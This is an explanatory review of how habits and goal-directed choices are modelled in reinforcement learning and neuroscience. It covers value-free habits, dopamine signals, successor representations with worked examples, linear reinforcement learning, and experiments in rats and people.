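The model-free account and the account of habits without values differ on what happens when a rat eats the devalued food again. In the model-free account, the stored value of pressing the lever falls with each disappointing pellet. A habit without values gets stronger each time the rat presses, however bad the pellet, and weakens only when the rat does something else.

Miller and colleagues give two main reasons for preferring their view. First, people and animals tend to repeat their earlier choices whether or not those choices were rewarded, and the rule produces this tendency directly. Second, brain studies have found that signals of model-free and model-based value largely overlap, in regions that other work links to goal-directed behaviour. They conclude that both algorithms may belong to the goal-directed system, with habits separate from it.

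Repetition can't fully explain the effect of overtraining, though. Free food made Adams's rats insensitive to devaluation without any extra pressing, and rats on ratio schedules have stayed goal-directed despite long practice. In the full model, how strongly the outcome depends on the action also affects the balance between the two systems. This might explain the ratio results, but it is less clear whether it explains the effect of free food.

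*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* keeps value-free habits but removes the arbitrator. A preference for each possible response builds up over time until one reaches a threshold. Habit strength sets where each preference starts, and the value of the goals determines how fast it rises. When a habit is strong, the preference for its response starts close to the threshold and can reach it before the goals have had much influence. This would explain why people in forced-response experiments made habitual errors only when they had little time.

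### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

If the brain learns habits by repetition, it may have an error signal for the difference between the action an animal takes and the action it was expected to take. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, report such a signal in mice. Each mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, and then had to go to a left or right port for water. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, but hardly responded to the water.

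The signal changed as the repetition rule predicts, which suggests that it doesn't simply reflect movement. It shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound (nine mice, p = 0.006), and changes in how fast or how far they turned didn't explain the decline. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger signal again (six mice, p = 0.01). Giving the mice more or less water than usual had no significant effect on it.

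The researchers then used light to trigger extra dopamine in this region as mice began to move in response to one of the sounds. Over the session, the mice became more likely to choose that side at both light levels tested (p = 0.018 in ten mice and p < 0.001 in seven). The light didn't push them to that side on the trial itself, so it seems to have affected learning. Triggering dopamine when the mice reached the side port had no such effect.

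Greenstreet and colleagues also found evidence of control passing between systems. Silencing cells in the tail of the striatum made no significant difference early in training, but it increasingly disrupted mice's choices once they got more than about 65% of trials right. In the accompanying model, a system that learned only by repetition never solved the task, because it began by choosing at random and kept doing so. However, a reward-based system learned faster when the repetition system was added. Control then passed to the repetition system without an arbitrator, but only because the researchers let the reward-based system's action weights decay over time.

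This is good evidence that the brain can strengthen actions by repetition. It is weaker evidence about habits in the usual sense, because the researchers didn't test whether the mice would keep responding for an outcome they no longer wanted. The tail of the striatum is also separate from the dorsolateral region that the lesion studies linked to habits, although Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine there may serve the same function.

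Dopamine may also signal other kinds of error. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded from two other parts of the striatum in rats. Dopamine there tracked errors in predicting reward, and also errors in predicting neutral cues before they had been associated with reward. A model-based learner needs errors about neutral cues to learn which events follow which. Dopamine activity during a task is therefore not enough to show that the animal is learning model-free values.

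### Habits as short descriptions

Why would a brain keep a second, cruder system at all? Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, suggest that it helps an animal apply what it has learned to new tasks. A learner that memorises every detail of past situations copes badly with new ones, whereas a learner that looks for the shortest adequate description tends to pick out what the situations have in common. Moskovitz and colleagues trained an artificial agent to maximise

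E[R] − λ [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

The first term is the agent's expected total reward. The control policy π decides what the agent actually does, and π₀ is a simpler default policy. L(π₀) is the length of the shortest description of the default policy, and L(π | π₀) is the extra length needed to describe how the control policy departs from it. The weight λ sets how much brevity matters compared with reward. The agent does best if its default policy is simple but covers most of what the agent usually does.

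Both policies were neural networks that received the same information. In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places the agent had to go to, and one place came up more often. The default network learned to ignore the cue. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more common place. Some people with damage to the front of the brain make a similar mistake and head for familiar destinations when asked to find new ones.

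The agent also became less flexible with training. When a reward stopped depending on an action, an agent with little training soon gave up the action, while one with long training persisted. By then the default policy had learned the rewarded action, and the control policy incurred a penalty for departing from that policy. Removing the default policy reduced this persistence, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum does in rats.

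This account resembles "Habits without values" because its default policy learns by copying what the agent does. It adds a reason for the copying, and its agents did learn new tasks faster than agents trained for reward alone. The simulations reproduce the general pattern of the animal results but not the numbers, so they can't show how much practice a real habit should take.

### The two-step task

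Most human research on the two algorithms uses a task that Daw, Gershman and others introduced in 2011. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool et al., 2017) describes the original version as having three states in two stages, with two actions in each state. Each first-stage action usually leads to one particular state of the two in the second stage, but occasionally leads to the other. The second choice either earns a reward or doesn't, with a probability that drifts over time.

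Suppose that option A usually leads to a pink screen and option B to a blue one. A person chooses A, but this time gets the blue screen and wins a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a reward followed it. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because the blue screen seems rewarding and B usually leads there. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a person relies on each algorithm from how rewards and unusual transitions affect the next first-stage choice. People usually show a mixture of the two patterns, and disrupting the prefrontal cortex makes their choices less model-based.

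There are good reasons not to treat the model-free part of this mixture as a measure of habit. Moskovitz and colleagues cite studies in which scores on the task didn't match other measures of habitual or goal-directed control. Model-free choices in the task are also quite unlike overtrained lever pressing. They depend on the reward from the previous trial, whereas a habitual rat keeps pressing even though the reward has lost its value.

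Simulations make the division look even less clean. With carefully chosen settings, the control policy of Moskovitz and colleagues produced the model-based pattern and the default policy produced the model-free one. Across a wider range of settings, either policy could produce either pattern, a mixture of both, or just a tendency to repeat earlier choices. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, argue that researchers should move past such two-way divisions. At the least, a devaluation test and a two-step score shouldn't count as two measurements of the same thing.

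### One system instead of two

The shift towards habits might not need two competing systems. Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, simulated an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and then adds a stored value for everything beyond that point. The agent combines both parts in the same way for every choice, so the model doesn't need a mechanism to arbitrate between them.

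The simulated agent pressed a lever for food on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds, in half-hour sessions. After 1 to 40 sessions, the researchers changed the food's value from 1 to −1 and tested the agent without food. Devaluation still clearly reduced pressing after 25 sessions, but its effect shrank as training increased. The results were the same when the researchers switched off all learning before the test, so the agent's choices must have changed as soon as the food lost its value.

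Okitsu and Sakai attribute the decline to the two parts learning at different speeds. The agent quickly learns what each action leads to next, but needs many more sessions to learn long-term values. As those values grow, they make up a larger share of each decision, and devaluing the food doesn't change them until the agent has new experience. Practice therefore makes the agent less sensitive to devaluation, even though the way it chooses stays the same.

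This explanation is simpler than the arbitration theories, but it also predicts that sensitivity should decline with practice, so it doesn't explain the rats that became sensitive late. The lesion studies are probably a bigger problem. Daw and colleagues argued in 2005 that theories which blend the two algorithms can't easily explain why damage to different brain regions removes different kinds of control. Okitsu and Sakai's model stores values for states, not actions, so the agent has to look at least one step ahead to choose anything. If damage to the prelimbic cortex removed that ability, rats should have trouble choosing what to do. But rats with this damage learn to press the lever as fast as other rats, and only fail to stop when the food loses its value.

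## The successor representation and how it works

Okitsu and Sakai's simulated agent looks a few steps ahead and relies on stored values for everything beyond that. An agent with a successor representation (SR) instead stores where each state tends to lead in the long run and, separately, how rewarding each state is. To value a state, it multiplies the two and adds up the results. It can therefore respond to a new reward at once, without searching through possible sequences of steps.

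Dayan introduced the successor representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993) to help a learner generalise. An animal that finds food somewhere should assign a higher value to the places that lead there, which aren't always the places nearby. Two spots on opposite sides of a wall may be close together but lead to different parts of a maze. Dayan argued that a learner should treat states as similar when their successors, the states that tend to follow them, are similar.

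### A worked example

Suppose an animal can start in state 1 or state 2. State 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, where the animal gets a reward of 10. State 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, where it gets a reward of 1. The trial ends after either reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces the weight of a future visit by a tenth.

The SR is a table M, with a row for each state the animal might be in now and a column for each state it might visit. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, define each entry as

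M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The sum runs over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The term 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the animal is in state s′ after t steps and 0 if it isn't, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. So M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ for an animal starting in s, where a visit now counts as 1, a visit after one step as 0.9, and a visit after two steps as 0.81.

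| From state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The animal also stores a list R of what each state is worth in itself, which here is 10 for state 5, 1 for state 6 and 0 for the rest. The long-run value of a state is then

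V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

or V = MR for short. For the two starting states this gives

V(1) = 0.81 × 10 = 8.1

V(2) = 0.81 × 1 = 0.81

so the animal should start in state 1.

Some authors, including Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) in *Predictive representations*, start counting at the next state instead of the present one. Their version would give 9 and 0.9, but the choice between the two states would be the same.

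### Deriving the table from single steps

Let T(s, s′) be the probability that an animal in state s moves next to state s′, given how it usually behaves. In the example, T is 1 for the four links (1 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 5 and 4 to 6) and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the matrix T by itself gives the probabilities of being in each state after two steps, multiplying by T again gives them for three steps, and so on. Adding these up with the right discounts gives

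M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and counts the visit the animal is making now. The example needs only the first three terms, because no trial lasts longer than two steps.

When trials can go on indefinitely, the series never ends, but it still has a simple sum. Multiplying both sides by γT gives every term on the right except the first, so γTM = M − I. Rearranging gives (I − γT)M = I, and therefore

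M = (I − γT)⁻¹

Carvalho and colleagues describe the SR as a compiled version of the transition matrix. Compiling saves computation later, but a single entry no longer shows how the animal gets from one state to the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, an entry of 0.81 could mean that the animal is certain to visit the state after two steps, or that it has a 90% chance of visiting after one.

Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, shows that the same matrix underlies a web search method that ranks pages by how often someone would visit them if they clicked links at random and kept jumping back to a favourite page. The discount factor corresponds to the chance of clicking another link instead of jumping back. This suggests that M can also be read as the undiscounted expected number of visits if every trip had a one in ten chance of ending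 at each step.

### Learning the table from experience

An animal doesn't have to know T to learn M. It can use temporal-difference learning, the same method that a model-free learner uses for values. After moving from s to s′, it updates the whole row for s:

M(s, :) ← M(s, :) + α [ 1ₛ + γM(s′, :) − M(s, :) ]

Here 1ₛ is a row with a 1 in the column for s and zeros elsewhere, and α is the learning rate. The row for s should equal one visit to s plus the discounted row for the next state. The term in square brackets is the difference between that target and the current row. It is like a reward prediction error, but with a separate error for every state.

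If the learning rate is 0.5 and the table starts at zero, the animal's first trip through states 1, 3 and 5 gives each state's row an entry only for that state itself. On the second trip, the entry for state 5 in row 3 rises to 0.225. The entry for state 5 in row 1 stays at zero until the third trip, when it rises to about 0.1, and it then climbs towards 0.81 on later trips. Predictions spread back one step per trip, just as stored values do, so the SR doesn't make the first round of learning any faster.

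An animal can learn M without any reward, by wandering through an empty maze, and then use it when food appears. Russek and colleagues simulated this in a version of Tolman's latent learning experiment. They let an agent explore a maze at random, then repeatedly placed it at the reward site without letting it travel there from anywhere else. On the first test from the start of the maze, the agent's values favored the shortest path. An agent with ordinary stored values had learned nothing about the route, even though the researchers let it look one step ahead.

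In these simulations, the agent learned the rewards by applying the usual reward prediction error to the rows of M. This was part of the successor representation's appeal to neuroscientists, because if dopamine carries this error, the circuits thought to store model-free values could also produce flexible choices, provided they received predictions of future states as input.

### Swapping the rewards, then the links

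Suppose state 5 is now worth 1 and state 6 is worth 10. The animal finds this out by being placed in those two states, so it never travels there from the start. Only R changes. Multiplying the old table by the new rewards gives

V(1) = 0.81 × 1 = 0.81

V(2) = 0.81 × 10 = 8.1

and the animal switches to state 2 on its next choice. Researchers call this kind of change reward revaluation. A model-free learner would go on choosing state 1 until enough disappointing trips had corrected its stored values.

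Outcome devaluation is a form of reward revaluation, so an animal with an SR would pass the standard test for goal-directed action. A rat that stops pressing for food it no longer likes may have thought through each step: pressing the lever, going to the cup and eating. Or it may have combined a stored prediction that pressing leads to eating with the food's new value. The devaluation test can't distinguish these two processes, and much of the evidence for model-based planning in animals comes from tests of this kind.

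If the original rewards are restored and the links are swapped, state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5. The animal learns this over a number of trials that start in states 3 and 4. Rows 3 and 4 of its table become correct, and it values state 3 at 0.9 and state 4 at 9. But it hasn't returned to states 1 and 2, so their rows haven't changed. It still values state 1 at 8.1 and state 2 at 0.81, when the true values are now reversed, so it makes the wrong choice.

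This is transition revaluation. An agent that plans gets it right because it knows that state 1 leads to state 3 and has just learned that state 3 leads to state 6. An agent with an SR has to make the trip again. With a learning rate of 0.5, one trip from each starting state brings both values to about 4.5. After a second trip from each, state 2 leads by 6.3 to 2.6.

Russek and colleagues found the same failure in a simulated detour. After their agent had learned the shortest route to a reward, they blocked the route and repeatedly placed the agent next to the barrier. When they returned it to the start, it still headed for the barrier. None of the other settings they tried, such as a faster learning rate, let an algorithm pass a test it had failed, so the error comes from what the agent stores.

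### Predictions tied to old behaviour

The example with swapped rewards makes the SR look more flexible than it is, because the animal has no more decisions to make after its first choice. In most environments it has further decisions to make, so the transition matrix T depends on its policy, meaning what it usually does in each state, and therefore M does too. In a small grid used as an example by Carvalho and colleagues, an agent's expected visits to one particular state are 0.16 if it moves at random and 0.66 if it heads straight for its goal. The goal-seeking agent's expected visits to a state off the shortest path are zero.

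To see why this matters, give state 4 a second exit, to a state 7 that is worth nothing. The animal learns always to leave state 4 for state 6, so its table contains no expected visits from state 2 to state 7. Then put a reward of 15 in state 7 and show it to the animal by placing it there. Starting in state 2 is now worth 0.81 × 15 = 12.15, if the animal goes on to take the new exit. But its own calculation gives

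V(2) = 0.81 × 1 + 0 × 15 = 0.81

and it keeps choosing state 1, for 8.1. Placed in state 4, the same animal could compare the two exits and take the better one. At the start, though, its predictions still assume that it will take the old exit.

Researchers call this policy revaluation. Only a reward has changed, as in the case the SR handled easily, but the agent must make a different choice later on to benefit from it. An agent with an SR therefore adjusts reliably to new rewards only while its old behaviour remains roughly right.

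According to *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021), the central difficulty in planning is that the best action now depends on the best action at the next step, which depends on the one after that. The successor representation avoids this problem by assuming that later choices are fixed.

Learning the table while exploring at random helps a little. If the animal had taken each exit from state 4 half the time, both entries would be 0.405 and the estimated value of state 2 would be 6.48, which is closer to the true value but still below 8.1. With a reward of 20 in state 7, the estimate would be 8.5, just enough to exceed 8.1. Piray and Daw point out that for any fixed policy, including a random one, one can construct a problem on which the SR fails.

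### Compared with stored values and planning

In the table, S is the number of states. The last three rows show whether an agent chooses correctly at the start when it has learned about a change only at the place where the change happened.

| | Stored values | Successor representation | Look-ahead planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent stores | Long-run value of each state or action | Expected visits from every state to every other, and the reward in each | Where each action leads next, and the reward in each state |
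| Memory | S numbers, or S for each action | S² + S numbers | Up to S² numbers for each action, though usually far fewer, plus S rewards |
| Work when choosing | Looking up a number | One round of multiplying and adding | A search that grows with the number of steps and options |
| Reward revaluation | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Transition revaluation | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Policy revaluation | Wrong | Usually wrong | Right |

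The SR saves time at the moment of choice but uses more memory. A maze with 10,000 squares needs a table of 100 million entries. A planner in the same maze stores at most four neighbours for each square, or 40,000 links. But with two options at every step, it faces 1,024 possible routes when looking ten steps ahead. The SR is most useful to an agent whose surroundings stay the same while its goals often change.

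### Rebuilding the table

One repair is to keep the single-step matrix T as well, and calculate M from it at each choice. Russek and colleagues' agent did this and solved the detour, because the new barrier changed one row of T and the calculation updated every row of M. It still failed at policy revaluation, because T itself records old choices. In the example, T contains no link from state 4 to state 7, because the animal never took it. The repair also loses much of the speed that made the SR attractive.

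The other repair updates the table between choices, through replay. The agent stores each step it takes and later applies the learning rule to these stored steps again. After the links have changed, replaying an old step from state 1 to state 3 corrects row 1 just as a real trip would. To cope with policy revaluation, the agent learns predictions for state-action pairs, and during replay it assumes it will take whichever next action looks best given the current rewards. Replaying the step from state 2 to state 4 then shifts its predictions towards state 7.

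With 10,000 replayed steps, this agent chose correctly after policy revaluation, and with enough replay it passed the other tests too. With too little replay, it behaved like an ordinary SR agent, which could adjust to a moved reward but not to a barrier or a change of policy. Dyna, an older method that uses replay to correct stored values directly, failed all three tests when it had too little replay. If animals combine the SR with replay, cutting short their rest or distracting them during it should harm their adjustment to new links more than to new rewards.

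### A default policy

Piray and Daw's solution, which they call linear reinforcement learning, changes the problem the agent is solving. The agent has a default policy, a rough assumption about what it will do in each state. It may depart from this policy, but every departure incurs a cost. The agent then tries to maximise its total reward minus

λ KL(π ‖ π_d)

where π is the policy it follows and π_d is the default. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets how heavily the difference counts.

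The cost makes the calculation easier. With λ set to 1 and no discounting, the best achievable values satisfy

exp(V) = M P exp(R)

Here R lists the rewards at the possible goals, and P gives the probability of stepping straight to each goal from every other state. M, which Piray and Daw call the default representation, is a table like the SR, learned under the default policy. It stays the same when the goals change, and the agent can still use it to find a policy quite different from the default.

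In the extended example, suppose that by default the animal takes each exit from state 4 half the time. An ordinary SR without discounting would average the two rewards, valuing state 2 at (1 + 15) / 2 = 8, and the animal would wrongly choose state 1, which is worth 10. Under linear reinforcement learning, the value of state 2 is

log(0.5 e¹ + 0.5 e¹⁵) ≈ 14.3

which is close to the 15 that the animal would get by taking the best exit. If its default gives the two starting states equal chances, it chooses state 2 about 99% of the time.

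The default can also produce habits, because Piray and Daw let it drift slowly towards what the agent usually does. If long training had left the animal in the example with a default of taking the exit to state 6 on 99% of visits, the value of state 2 would fall to 10.4, and the animal would choose that state only about 60% of the time. Doubling λ would reduce this to about 12%. A large enough reward can overcome this animal's bias, unlike the habit of a rat that works steadily for food it doesn't want.

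Piray and Daw simulated such an agent in a building with four rooms, training it 1,000 times on one goal. When they moved the goal elsewhere in the same room, the overtrained agent did better than one with a uniform default policy. When they moved it to a different room, the overtrained agent did worse, because it tended to go into the old room first. Moskovitz and colleagues also explained habits by a default policy, but they used it to keep behaviour simple. In Piray and Daw's model, the default policy makes planning computationally practical and produces habits as a side effect.

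The method approximated full planning well. On a decision tree with seven levels and random costs, its choices were close to optimal on average over 100 simulations. In a 10-by-10 maze, it found the shortest path between every pair of squares. A new barrier still makes the stored table wrong, but the agent can fix it by adding a correction, which takes little computation if only a few links have changed. The agent can correct an ordinary SR the same way, but this isn't enough because the old policy is often wrong for the new layout.

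The method handles chance outcomes poorly because it assumes that the agent can control which state comes next. Suppose both actions in some state lead to a gain of 10 half the time and a loss of 10 otherwise. The state is worth zero on average, but the agent values it almost as if it could choose the gain, and may prefer it to a better alternative. Piray and Daw predict that people will either make this mistake or avoid it by planning more slowly. They knew of no test of this prediction when they wrote.

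### Successor features

A table with an entry for every pair of states is impractical when there are millions of states, or when an agent rarely sees exactly the same thing twice. Successor features, which Carvalho and colleagues explain in detail, replace the states with a short list of features that many states share. For a robot in a kitchen, the features might be whether there is an apple, some milk, a fork or a knife in view. If φ(s) is the list of features in state s, and the weights w specify how much the current task rewards each one, then

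R(s) = φ(s) · w

The agent learns the features it can expect to meet if it takes action a and then follows policy π:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + … ]

The value of action a in state s is ψ(s, a) · w. When the robot's task changes from finding a fork to finding milk, only w changes. If each state has its own feature, the method is identical to the SR.

These predictions are also tied to a policy, but an agent can keep a separate set for each policy it has learned. In generalised policy improvement, an agent facing a new task calculates the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. In the example, suppose the animal had once learned to take the exit to state 7, when there was food there, and had kept those predictions. It would then value state 2 at 12.15 under that older policy and 0.81 under the other, and would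 choose it over state 1.

If the new task's weights are a combination of the weights from training tasks, the resulting behaviour is guaranteed to be at least as good as every stored policy, though it may still fall well short of the best possible. If none of an animal's stored policies visits state 7, the animal gains nothing from the method, so its flexibility depends on how varied its past has been.

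The features are another difficulty. In most work researchers have designed them by hand. The method requires features that add up to the reward, and those a network learns may not. Newer methods use one neural network for many policies and include a description of the policy in its input. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related method in which the product of two networks predicts which states will follow. When trained on small or uninformative sets of recorded behaviour, this method overestimated the value of actions that weren't in the recordings. In one maze, Jeen removed every leftward move from the recordings, and the agent could reach neither of two goals. A version that lowered its value estimates for actions missing from the data reached both.

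### Predictions over longer actions

Another approach is to make the table less sensitive to the policy. The best individual steps differ from one goal to the next, but larger moves, such as going through the door into the next room, are useful for many goals. Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, build the table from such moves, called options. An option is a short policy with rules for where it can start and when it stops. Each row of the hierarchical table is the sum of the visits expected while an option runs and the discounted row for the state where it ends.

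They tested this in a simulated building with four rooms. Agents learned to reach one goal, 10 steps from the start by the shortest route, and then a different goal 18 steps away. Agents with ordinary and hierarchical tables could use the same eight options, so any difference had to come from the table. Over 20 runs of each, the hierarchical table changed less between the two goals (p < 0.001), and agents using it transferred more efficiently to the second goal (p = 0.008). The advantage remained when the agents had to build their options as they went along (p = 0.026).

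This is a weaker kind of flexibility than revaluation tests measure. Yu and Lengyel's agents used the rows of the table as input to a model-free learner, which still had to find the new goal and learn how to reach it over many attempts. The hierarchical table shortened this process but did not make the adjustment immediate.

The hierarchical SR also works alongside generalised policy improvement. The ordinary version of that method, which stores earlier policies, learned about as fast as an agent with a compressed hierarchical table and no stored policies (p = 0.199). An agent that combined the two learned faster than one with the compressed table alone (p = 0.007). Yu and Lengyel also used the hierarchical SR to guide exploration in larger, randomly generated mazes, where agents covered more ground than with an ordinary SR. But all their tests were in mazes, with a separate table entry for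 each state, and their strongest transfer results come from tasks that share a layout. When the layout changes, the options themselves may need revising, which they leave to future work.

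## Evidence that people and animals use successor representations

An animal that relies on a successor representation (SR) should adjust more easily to new rewards than to new links between states. Researchers have looked for this pattern in people's choices, and for the stored table M itself in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and navigation. The evidence from choices is fairly good, at least in people, but the evidence from brain recordings is divided.

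### Changed rewards and changed links

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested people with six states arranged as in the worked example, in two three-step sequences that ended in different rewards. Each state was a picture of a face, a scene or an object. Participants watched the sequences and sorted the pictures by category, which showed that they were paying attention.

Each participant played 20 games with three phases each. In the first phase, they saw both sequences from the beginning. They regularly chose between the two middle states, and the phase ended once they had picked the better one three times or had seen 20 presentations. They then rated how strongly they preferred one starting state to the other.

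In the second phase, the sequences began at the middle states, so participants never saw the starting states. The researchers swapped the two rewards in eight games, swapped the links from the middle states to the final ones in another eight, and changed nothing in the remaining four. Either swap reversed which starting state was better. In the third phase, participants had up to 20 seconds to rate the starting states again. The researchers scored them on how far their rating had moved towards the state that was now better.

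The analysis included 58 of the 69 recruits, because four hadn't learned the task in time and seven had sorted too many pictures wrongly. Scores were modestly higher after a change of rewards than after a change of links (about 0.4 standard deviations, p < 0.01). Both were far above the scores in the unchanged games (p < 0.001), where ratings barely moved. The gap between changed links and no change was about 1.2 standard deviations. Participants also took longer to answer after a change of links than after a change of rewards (p < 0.05).

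A model-free learner would fail both tests, and a planner that had learned the changes would pass both, so neither would score differently on the two tests. A mixture of the two can't explain the result either. If stored values had half the influence on each rating, ratings would shift half as much after both kinds of change, and the two scores would still be equal.

An SR alone predicts a larger difference than the one observed, because it shouldn't adjust to changed links at all. Momennejad and colleagues therefore combined the ratings of an SR learner and a planner, producing a model that adjusts fully to new rewards and partly to changed links. This model fitted best, but it had two adjustable parameters while the others had one each, and they fitted it to average scores. Its good fit therefore adds little evidence beyond the pattern in the scores themselves.

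Participants reached the learning criterion about equally quickly in both conditions, which counts against the simpler explanation that people learn new links less well than new rewards. A second experiment tested this explanation more directly.

Participants in that online experiment moved a figure through the rooms of a castle. The first room led to two middle rooms, and each middle room led to two of three treasure rooms. After 39 practice trials, something changed during nine trials that never began in the first room. Participants then made a single choice in the first room. Everyone played four games, one in which the rewards changed, one in which the links between rooms changed, one with a policy revaluation and one control. Of 115 recruits, 88 learned all four games well enough to be included.

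For the policy revaluation, the researchers made the least valuable treasure the most valuable, so participants had to choose differently in a middle room to reach it. Participants learned its new value by starting trials in the treasure rooms, as they did after an ordinary change of rewards. If their only difficulty were learning links between rooms, they should have found the two changes equally easy.

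The odds of switching to the better first choice were about 1.9 times as high after an ordinary change of rewards as after the policy revaluation (p = 0.004), and 2.2 times as high as after a change of links (p = 0.003). Policy revaluation and changed links were about equally hard to adjust to (p = 0.58), as the successor representation predicts.

These two experiments are the strongest behavioural evidence for the SR in people, because the same unusual pattern of errors appeared in quite different tasks. The policy result could also occur if people plan their first move but keep their old choice in the middle room without reconsidering it. That can't explain the first experiment, where participants had no choices to make along the way.

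### Partial success without planning

People's partial adjustment to changed links needn't come from planning. Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess (2019), in *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences*, simulated an SR learner that keeps track of how uncertain each entry in M is and which entries tend to vary together. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating uncertain estimates as new data arrive. Its learning rule is

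m ← m + K (φ − φ̂)

where m is the whole table M written out as one long list. The list φ has a 1 for the state that the learner has just left and zeros elsewhere, and φ̂ is what the current table predicts for that list. It is the row for the state just left minus the discounted row for the next state, and if the table is right, only the single visit to the state just left should remain. The matrix K determines how far the error moves each entry in the table.

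An ordinary SR learner that sees state 3 lead to state 6 corrects only its predictions from state 3. The Kalman learner also raises its prediction of reaching state 6 from state 1, because its predictions from states 1 and 3 varied together during training. In the simulation, it therefore adjusted partly, as people do, to changed links between states, without looking ahead or replaying old experiences.

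This flexibility takes a lot of memory. With six states, M has 36 entries, and the method needs 1,296 numbers to describe how they vary together. A maze with 100 squares would need 100 million such numbers, although Geerts and colleagues note that compression could reduce the memory required. The method also assumes that the world changes gradually, so it is poorly suited to a sudden swap.

The Kalman account weakens the case that people in these experiments were planning, but it does not weaken the case for the SR. It explains the response times less well. The Kalman learner does its extra computation during learning, so the account does not obviously explain why people take longer over their final choice when the links have changed. Planning would explain the delay if people look ahead mainly when they have noticed such a change.

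### How people learn the predictions and when they use them

Most simulations assume the one-step learning rule, which corrects one row of M at a time. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (2025) tested this assumption using the reaction times of people following sequences generated from a network of states. The best model learned mostly through eligibility traces, fading records of recently visited states that let each new observation correct the predictions from all those states at once. The model also needed a separate, simpler prediction based on what had occurred recently.

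In the worked example, with a learning rate of 0.5, the one-step rule left the prediction from state 1 to state 5 at zero until the third trip. With a full eligibility trace, the prediction would reach about 0.4 on the first trip. People may therefore learn long-range predictions much faster than the usual simulations suggest. But eligibility traces don't explain how people adjust to changed links, because the starting states never appear in the second phase, so they have no trace and their predictions aren't updated.

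In *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, Kahn and Daw (2025) studied when people rely on the SR and when they plan. The 100 participants looked for treasure by sailing to one of two islands and then choosing one of two boats there. Between voyages, a randomly selected boat came to the participant's home island, with or without treasure. A model-free learner can't connect this treasure with either island, because it got the treasure without sailing anywhere.

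Participants were more likely to sail to a boat's island after that boat had brought treasure (p < 0.001). A planner values an island by its better boat, so treasure from one boat raises the island's value mainly when the other boat is poor. An SR learner averages the two boats according to how often it has chosen each, so a new outcome changes the island's value mainly when it comes from the boat the learner usually takes. Participants showed both effects.

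The chances of finding treasure changed every 16 to 24 trials. The table shows how each kind of change would affect someone who has always taken the boat that was better at the start.

| Chances of treasure | Island A (usual boat, other boat) | Island B (usual boat, other boat) | SR learner prefers | Planner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.675, 0.325 | A | A |
| Usual boats swap chances, and so do the others | 0.675, 0.325 | 0.85, 0.15 | B | B |
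| Each usual boat swaps with the other boat on the opposite island | 0.325, 0.675 | 0.15, 0.85 | A | B |
| Boats swap within each island | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.325, 0.675 | B | A |

In 15 of the 21 changes, the old choices of boat remained correct, as in the table's second row, and the SR still picked the right island. Kahn and Daw estimated that the SR made up 60% of the mixture of SR and planning after these changes, but 34% after the other six (p < 0.006). The estimates for 93 participants differed in this direction, though the method makes people look more alike by pulling individual estimates towards the group average.

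People therefore seem to plan more when their old choices have become a poor guide. The study shows that people partly judge an option by what they usually do next, instead of by the best they could do next. It is weaker evidence for a long-range predictive map, because the stored predictions covered only one step, from an island to its boats.

The result also doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for the SR and planning. Kahn and Daw got much the same result from Piray and Daw's linear reinforcement learning model, in which a single calculation comes closer to full planning when λ is low and closer to an SR when it is high. The best-fitting λ was lower after changes that made old choices of boat misleading.

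### Rats and people in the same maze

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, gave both species the same navigation problem. Nine rats searched a real maze for chocolate milk, while 18 people wore a virtual-reality headset and searched a matching maze for a gold star worth money. The floor consisted of ten by ten sections, and the hidden goal always stayed in the same place. After training on the complete floor, the researchers removed sections to force detours. They used 25 layouts in turn, with ten trials on each, starting from different points. Each trial lasted up to 45 seconds.

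The researchers made three learning algorithms follow the routes that each rat and person had taken, and calculated how likely each algorithm was to choose the same steps. The SR learner best fit 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The model-free learner fit worst overall.

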